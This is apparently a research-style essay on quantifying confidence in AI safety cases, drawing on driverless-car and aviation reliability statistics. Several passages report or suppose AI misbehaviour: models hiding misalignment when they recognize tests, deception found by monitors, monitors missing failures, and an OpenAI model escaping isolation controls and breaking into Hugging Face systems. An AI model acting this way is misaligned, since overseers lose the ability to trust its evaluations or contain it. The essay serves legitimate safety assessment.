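Some components follow directly from a record. For example, a score sheet can show that a model scored below a certain level in an evaluation. Others are forecasts, such as that executives would take a profitable model offline, and for these the developer has to rely on somebody's judgement.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements repeatable with the panel that gave the 19% estimate for scheming. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, expert roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, saw a summary of the panel's answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

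The procedure's estimates for the defeaters varied little over ten repetitions, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. That makes them reproducible but not necessarily accurate. Copies of one model share its errors whatever role they play, so all 50 may give the same wrong answer. The estimates are also too imprecise for a target of 99.3%, because it allows only 0.7 percentage points of doubt and an error of one point would exceed that.

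### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The claim "the harmful-output rate is at most one in a million with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. An assurance case adds a third, a person's degree of belief that the whole argument holds, including the assumptions about sampling and grading that the 95% does not cover. The 95% describes only the reliability of the test procedure, so an executive who reads it as confidence that release is safe has mistaken it for the reliability of the whole argument.

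Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a claim to trust in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster predicts a sunny day and such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, the 95% confidence describes the forecaster's record, not the weather. The forecast can itself contain a probability, such as a 10% chance of rain, and one can still ask how reliable such forecasts have been.

A developer can often gain confidence in a claim by weakening it. "The model poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that is hard to believe. A weaker claim, such as "The probability that misuse causes more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%", may be easier to support. When the purpose of a case is to establish a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing the probability into the claim and building the argument to justify it.

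This lets the developer use knowledge about the particular system. If two safeguards protect against the same harm, for example, testing them together can support a limit on how often both fail. The high-probability bound therefore belongs in the argument as a claim. Doubts about the bound's assumptions are not part of the argument, but the previous section's formula for flawed arguments shows how much they can add to the risk.

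### The case for judgement without numbers

In interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for expressing confidence, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that a single number could capture the qualitative information underlying an argument. The one supporter had used a statistical network and found that experts could supply useful estimates for it. A 2017 review by Graydon and Holloway was also critical, finding that some proposed methods could give implausible results and that their inventors had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing whether they worked.

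Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method avoids these problems because it assigns numbers only to arguments that are already logically sound. But even they attach little meaning to the absolute figure for a whole case and recommend using it for comparisons.

Barrett and colleagues give an example of such a comparison. Suppose that resolving the doubt about undetected attacks would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, and resolving the doubt about executives would raise confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90%. Under the product rule, the first improvement raises overall confidence from 17% to 25% and the second only to 20%, so the developer should start with the first if the effort is similar. The ranking would be the same whatever confidence the other five components had, because they multiply both results equally. The sum-of-doubts rule is less helpful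 here because the doubts would still exceed 100% after either improvement, so the score would stay at zero.

The exercise may benefit a developer in ways that have little to do with the score. People who build a safety case want to show that their system is safe, which makes them prone to overlook evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning others to look for defeaters, first within the company and then outside it. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One reviewer said they found this partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. Calculations with the original team's numbers would not have revealed the danger, because the team hadn't included it.

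The reviewer can record such a judgement in a "sentencing statement", which explains why the argument is convincing, what evidence would refute it and which doubts the reviewer explored. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks. But when confidence is expressed in words, a reader may accept seven claims that are each "very likely" without noticing that, at 90% each, the product rule gives less than an even chance that all seven are true.

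### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's published test for deployment is qualitative. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cybersecurity test.

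The following month, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it then described a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

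The most precise figures in 日本時事新聞's account of the document are response times, such as the 35-second stop. These help show that the company can act on an alarm, but they don't put a bound on how often a model does something harmful. OpenAI's incident reports are useful because they record defeaters that turned out to be true. In July 2026, one of its models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any safety case that relied on those controls would have been wrong, and OpenAI changed the controls. It also acknowledges that, in the research stage, a model's alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm.

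Anthropic's August report is closer to an assurance case in form. Its section on misalignment breaks an overall assessment into eight numbered claims with supporting sub-claims, and lists limitations separately. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. The claims express degrees of probability and harm in words.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording |
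|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment exists | "very unlikely" |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
| Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | "low" |

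Calculating with these words requires a numerical range for each. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% to 5% and "somewhat likely" means 55% to 75%. The chance that pervasive misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to mitigate it would then be between 0.25% and 2.25%. Two readers who fully agreed with the report could therefore differ by a factor of nine in their estimates of that risk.

The claim about pervasive misalignment also shows how the structure of an argument can matter more than its numbers. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four sub-claims, none of which is as strong. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experience with adversarially designed training and the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". These sub-claims can support the conclusion only as separate lines of evidence that reinforce one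 another, because a conclusion that required all of them to hold could be no stronger than the weakest.

How much the lines of evidence reinforce one another depends on whether they share a flaw. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of misalignment, and each line of evidence reduces the odds by a factor of three. Four independent lines would bring the chance down to about 0.3%, but four that repeat the same information would leave it at about 8%. One plausible shared flaw is that models may recognize tests and hide misalignment during them. That would make both the alignment assessment and the good record of earlier models less convincing, at least where that record comes from tests.

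A bound on harmful outputs would help with only some of Anthropic's claims. It could support a claim about known misalignment, where the developer knows what kind of failure to count. Pervasive misalignment is a property of the whole model, so three million prompts to one model provide only one trial of the process that trained it. Even if a developer had trained 20 comparable models and could be sure that none was misaligned, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one is misaligned would be about 14%.

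### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed parts of Anthropic's report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. A reviewer with this access can check whether the report's conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but not whether the description is accurate.

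METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went deeper. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer and a company can therefore agree that risk is low and still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, which matters because the company's safety policy may attach obligations to crossing it.

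Readers outside METR can check much less. METR states in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence was withheld but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

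Both companies have since given outside assessors more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic began in October to give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

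Such access lets reviewers look for defeaters in the raw evidence, for example by checking whether a monitor finds planted failures. It may not produce a number everyone accepts. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

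## What records of deployed systems can show

Once a system is in use, its developer can count real failures instead of arguing that test cases resemble real ones. But evidence about rare failures accumulates slowly, and two papers published in 1993 calculated how slowly for software that lives depend on. Aviation guidance called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

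### Waiting for rare failures

A system that fails once in a billion hours runs for 114,000 years on average before it fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000. The exception is software that acts rarely but runs fast. If it handles one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 16 days.

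Extrapolating from past bug fixes doesn't save enough time either. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the level required for the ten-hour flight. Even if the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

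Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

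Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a long run without failure implies about the future. Suppose a program fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). An assessor who knows nothing about λ might treat every value as equally plausible, which is called a uniform prior. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem weights each value by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a program with that rate would have lasted so long, and rescaling gives the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this density:

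P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year, but only a 9% chance of running for ten more. The assessor would have to observe a billion hours without failure before the chance of a billion more reached one half.

The uniform prior is questionable because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as just as plausible as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". A prior proportional to 1/√λ favours lower rates and, by their general formula, raises the chance of running without failure for as long again from 50% to 71%. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would then take 333 million hours of observation, or 38,000 years, which is a third of the time needed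 under the uniform prior but still impractical.

Only strong prior beliefs shorten the required testing time much more, and those beliefs need evidence of their own. In one example, an assessor who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have given it a 46% chance before the test began.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the testing equipment and the grader then mattered more.

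### How far a driverless car must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the paper came out, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

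A real fleet will probably have some deaths, and then it would have to drive farther, about 435 million miles if there is one death. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to match that rate.

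To drive hundreds of millions of miles before deployment, developers would have to run something close to the finished service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until very many driverless cars are on the road. The first passengers and other road users would then bear a risk that nobody had measured.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

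A developer usually knows something about a car before it goes on the road. But Bayesian inference normally needs a complete prior distribution, and an assessor who has evidence for only one or two statements about the car has to invent the rest of the distribution. If the record contains few or no failures, the invented part can determine the answer.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, then draws the least favourable conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with those statements would give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate per mile is at or below an engineering goal g, and a minimum rate below which no car could go. The aim is to show that the rate is at most p, a less demanding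 bound than g.

If the record contains no deaths, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining doubt just above p, since a car slightly worse than the claim is the hardest to expose by driving. To reach confidence c, the fleet needs approximately

n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − g)

miles without a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, set p at the human death rate, g at a hundredth of it and the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. They calculated 476 million miles for a prior confidence of 10% and 69 million for 90%. The other figures below follow from the same method.

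| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.5 billion |

If the assessor starts out 50% confident, the amount of driving required is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts at 95% is already confident enough without any driving. At 90%, less driving is required, but mostly because the evidence for the prior has to supply the proof that driving would have supplied.

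One death removes most of that saving. Under the stated beliefs, a car that meets the goal might be as safe as the floor, which would make a death almost impossible. A death is therefore strong evidence for the other possibility, that the car is worse than human drivers. An assessor who could justify a floor of 10⁻¹² would need about 0.9 billion miles instead of 1.6 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulations and on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also suggest using the share of similar systems that later proved as safe as expected. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the probability that the next project will succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2), for an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n similar projects. Reaching 90% takes eight successes. For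 this goal, each success would be a car shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers, which takes about 27.5 billion miles without a death. An assessor must therefore get most of the 90% from engineering arguments, which are themselves open to doubt.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the chance that a system will handle its next m demands without failing. With a complete uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row give a 99% chance of 46 more. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the number of successes required rose to 46,861. About nine tenths of the apparent reduction in testing had come from the exact shape of the prior, for which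 an assessor may have no evidence.

The extension also handles records that contain failures. After a failure, some sets of beliefs support no useful claim, however many successes follow. If an assessor's only belief is that the software is probably free of faults, one failure shows that it has a fault, and the assessor then has no basis for ruling out software that nearly always fails. The least favourable prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is conservative for a bound on the failure rate may not be conservative for a claim about future operation.

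### What pooling hides

These calculations treat all miles alike. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this can make even conservative Bayesian inference too optimistic. Road, weather and traffic affect the risk, and the mix of conditions can change after the record ends. Popov instead estimates a failure rate for each operating condition and weights it by how common that condition is, treating both as uncertain.

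Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, including 3 million miles on freeways. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the death rate is one per 100 million miles for all driving combined, but one per million miles for freeway driving alone. If the company then moves half its driving to freeways, the combined limit no longer applies to the fleet.

In constructed examples, Popov found that the predicted risk can rise even when a car drives without an accident. This could happen if the driving reveals that more of the miles are hard than the assessor expected. If a car has one fatal accident per 100 million easy miles and 20 per 100 million hard ones, the average is 1.95 when 5% of miles are hard and 4.8 when 20% are. A short record without accidents does little to lower the estimates of these two rates, but it can show that hard conditions are more common.

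Dividing a record into many conditions leaves little evidence about each. Someone also has to choose the conditions, and a danger that nobody listed stays hidden inside one of them.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if failures tend to come in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each failure is followed by another with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a long clean record provides only about as much evidence as a tenth as many independent cases. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles would rise to about 2.75 billion.

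### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has a record long enough to compare with these figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas at the average local rate. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

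Waymo publishes each reduction as a percentage and as a number of crashes, which together give the underlying counts. The exact 95% intervals below are calculated from those counts. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
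| Airbag deployment | about 435 | about 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, but a biased comparison could in principle. Human drivers may drive on different streets or at different times, though the mismatch in streets would have to be very large to account for an 82% reduction. Human drivers also don't report every minor crash, but that would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

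An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its 68% reduction and Waymo's 82% measure different things. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate in one of the four cities, Austin. The combined figure does not show that exception, as we would expect from Popov's argument.

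The record is much less informative about deaths. Waymo (2026) counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. At the national rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths. Even if none of Waymo's roughly three crashes in the combined category had killed anyone, the 95% upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. If each had killed one person, the limit would be about 2.9. The national rate also includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a close match for taxis in cities.

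The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because serious injuries and deaths usually have the same causes. That inference assumes that driverless cars don't have some rare, unusually deadly kind of crash, and a few hundred million miles of driving aren't enough to rule one out.

### A failure that caused no crash

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By the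 end of November, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

The 82% figure is consistent with the ban. Waymo's statistics count crashes, so a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anything adds miles to them but no crashes. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also describes its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, so they were not designed for judging freeway driving.

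A recurring failure may barely change the average injury rate even when it does cause injuries. Suppose a car meets a confusing road closure once in a million miles, mishandles half of these closures, and injures someone in one of every 100 it mishandles. Over 271 million miles, that would add one or two injury crashes to about 185. To learn how well the car handles closures, a regulator has to count them all, including those that end harmlessly.

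Because the cars share their software, such a failure can also happen in many of them within a short time. If construction work increases or the company opens service on more freeways, the number of failures rises even though the cars haven't changed.

### New software and the old record

Strictly, only the miles driven since the last change to a system are evidence about the current version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this could make the system.

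This problem is manageable for injuries. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. Human drivers would have about 14 injury crashes over that weekly distance, while Waymo's average implies two or three. If a new version had three in its first week, the 95% upper limit on its expected weekly number would be about eight, so a week could be enough to show that it was still safer than human drivers. To show the same for deaths, a version would have to stay unchanged for more than 16 months and cause none.

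Salako and Muhammad describe an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is repaired, a cautious assessor should keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Restarting the count from zero would treat the failure as if it belonged to a different system. In the example with 4,602 successes, a system that fails on its 2,000th demand would need 6,602 demands in all if the count restarted, but 9,229 if the failure stayed in the record.

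When engineers make a small change that they understand well, some of the system's earlier record should still count. Zhao and colleagues (2020) let the assessor state a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related, for example after a software update or a move to easier roads. The old record then counts in proportion to the evidence for that belief. A record from city streets would give little support to a claim about freeways unless someone could show why the risk on freeways should be no higher.

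### Rates from language models in use

Developers of language models have far more uses to count than Waymo has miles, but they publish few failure rates. *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) gives one of the clearest. OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in the models' written reasoning across a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning mode. These percentages cover only responses from reasoning models, so they do not measure the rate of deception across all ChatGPT answers or the share of users who were deceived.

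The choice of denominator can change a rate several times over. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' distress, not mistakes by the model. OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by about 65%, but without a starting rate, a percentage reduction can't support a bound on how often those responses occur.

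In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million whole conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm, so a developer who relied on complaints would have missed many of them.

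In all such figures, a failure that nobody notices counts as a success, because it is included in the total number of uses but not in the number of failures. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are wrong, and users notice 300 of them and report 10. The reported error rate is then 1 in 100,000, while the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Driverless cars have this problem to a lesser degree, because a crash that triggers an airbag is hard to overlook. But if a fluent answer gives a wrong drug dose, the developer's records may not show the error, even if it harms someone weeks later.

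An automated monitor finds more failures than users report, but it also flags some acceptable answers and misses some failures. The true failure rate is the flagged rate multiplied by the share of flags that are correct, then divided by the share of failures that the monitor catches. If the monitor flagged 2.1% of answers, 90% of those flags were correct, and it caught half of all failures, the true rate would be 3.8%. Reviewers can correct for false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but the missed failures are among the unflagged answers, which are far more numerous and which nobody checks.

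The bias can also grow as models improve. Obvious mistakes are the easiest to train away, so those that remain may be harder to detect. The recorded error rate would then fall faster than the true one. Zhao and colleagues warn of a similar effect in road tests with a human behind the wheel. As the car improves, drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should.

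A developer can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by having experts review a random sample of the answers it passed. But when failures are rare, the sample must be very large to give a precise estimate. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 1 answer in 10,000 as a failure, and experts find no failures in 3,000 unflagged answers. The rate of missed failures could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the total failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to about 11 in 10,000.

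Comparing two detectors can help estimate the number of failures when they are too rare for a random sample. If one detector finds 100 failures, the other finds 80, and 40 are common to both, the second has found 40% of the first one's failures. If it also finds 40% of all failures, there are about 200 in total, of which both detectors missed 60. The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same failures, as two language models often do.

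## How aviation, nuclear, medical and road-vehicle regulators treat probabilities

Aircraft, reactors, medical tests and cars all go into service before any record can show how rarely they fail, so regulators in each field have had to decide how much weight to give a probability calculated beforehand. Aviation has the strictest figure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both want any catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

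### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure belongs to paragraph 25.1309 of both agencies' rules for large aeroplanes. The European guidance on it, published together with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, derives it from three numbers. Historical records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours, and regulators thought that new designs should do no worse. But nobody can check a total like that until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft. Regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

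10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this reasoning to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators limited the combined probability of all its catastrophic failure conditions to one in ten million per hour, without setting a figure for each. They found it impractical to add up every hazard, so they adopted the equal shares, and the FAA adopted their approach in 1982. The accident rate used as the starting point is less certain than the result suggests. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, in the trade magazine Vertical, gives about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. By that figure, the same target required a fourfold improvement rather than just keeping the rate from rising.

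Dividing the total into shares uses the union bound in reverse. A hundred conditions at one in a billion add up to at most one in ten million, whether or not the failures are independent. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, the limit on the total rises to three in ten million. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, because data on component failures are rarely precise.

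The FAA has kept these values because aircraft designed under the whole method, of which the calculation is only a part, have had an acceptable safety record in service. It does not treat the values as goals for the accident rate.

### Not expected in the life of the fleet

The rule requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The agencies define this term and the milder ones both in words and in figures.

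| Failure condition | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly | Meaning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | may happen to every aircraft of the type |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | may happen several times across a number of aircraft |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | may happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet |
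| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | not expected in the life of the whole fleet |

The wording in the last row is stricter than the numerical limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, one condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring, so it is reasonable not to expect it. But a hundred conditions at the limit would cause about ten catastrophes. The fleet can meet the wording only if most conditions are far below the limit, or if there are far fewer than a hundred.

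When the wording of the requirement conflicts with the numerical probability, the wording takes precedence. According to the FAA, a manufacturer that calculates a probability of one in a billion has not complied if relevant experience shows that the failure can happen. The manufacturer has to give convincing evidence that the failure will not occur in service at all, provided that the aircraft is built, flown and maintained as approved.

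The FAA also restricts averaging. Some failures are dangerous only during one phase of flight, such as landing. A manufacturer could make such a failure look rarer by averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight, but the FAA wants its risk counted per flight, as if the flight had lasted one hour.

### No single failure, however unlikely

The FAA does not accept a design in which one broken part can bring down the aircraft just because that part is very unlikely to break. Engineers must assume that any single element may fail on any flight, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure so physically implausible that any experienced person would rule it out, and it does not allow probability calculations in that judgement.

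A "single failure" here includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. The manufacturer must show independence because the calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of redundant parts, which gives far too low a figure if the parts can fail from the same cause. The agencies therefore want separate studies of shared causes, including fire, leaking fluids, maintenance mistakes and errors in a specification that several parts follow.

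A backup may also have failed months ago without anyone noticing. When a catastrophe requires two failures, and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, EASA limits the chance that the hidden failure is already present to 1 in 1,000. If a backup fails once in a million hours, mechanics must therefore check it at least every 1,000 hours. The chance of the second failure must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. A design that only just met both limits could have a catastrophe about once in 100 million hours, so it must also meet the separate limit of one in a billion hours.

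The resulting number is very different from a PAC guarantee. Engineers calculate it from component failure rates and the logic of the design, often using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a catastrophe back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The number has no stated δ, but the FAA asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data, and to add a safety margin where they can't validate them.

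### What regulators leave out of the sum

The agencies do not assign a probability to every danger. They consider it infeasible to do so for mistakes by pilots or mechanics, so specialists judge whether people will notice a warning and have time to act. Emergency exits and lighting are exempt from the probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define suitable scenarios. Regulators instead prescribe design features and specific reliability demonstrations for this equipment. A general-purpose chatbot presents a similar difficulty because nobody can list in advance what people will ask it.

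Software is the most important omission from these probability calculations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) explains that "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and testing. Engineers can estimate how fast a metal part will wear out by measuring similar parts, but a programming error is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Testing also cannot establish that software's failure probability is as low as one in a billion, as Butler and Finelli's calculations showed.

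Regulators therefore judge software by how people developed it. They call this development assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. Replying to an objection from Airbus, EASA explained that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, so developers must meet a standard of work instead of a probability.

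For software, that standard is DO-178C, which an industry committee finished in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. At Level A, developers must trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes following DO-178C as an acceptable way to comply but not the only one. In Europe, EASA's guidance AMC 20-115D (2017) requires a company that proposes another way to ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

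Nobody has derived one in a billion from the objectives, which is the weakness of this arrangement. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the assurance case that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found it difficult to discern the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions, and they found that the argument relies heavily on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirements are wrong, a team can meet every objective and still produce software that does the wrong thing.

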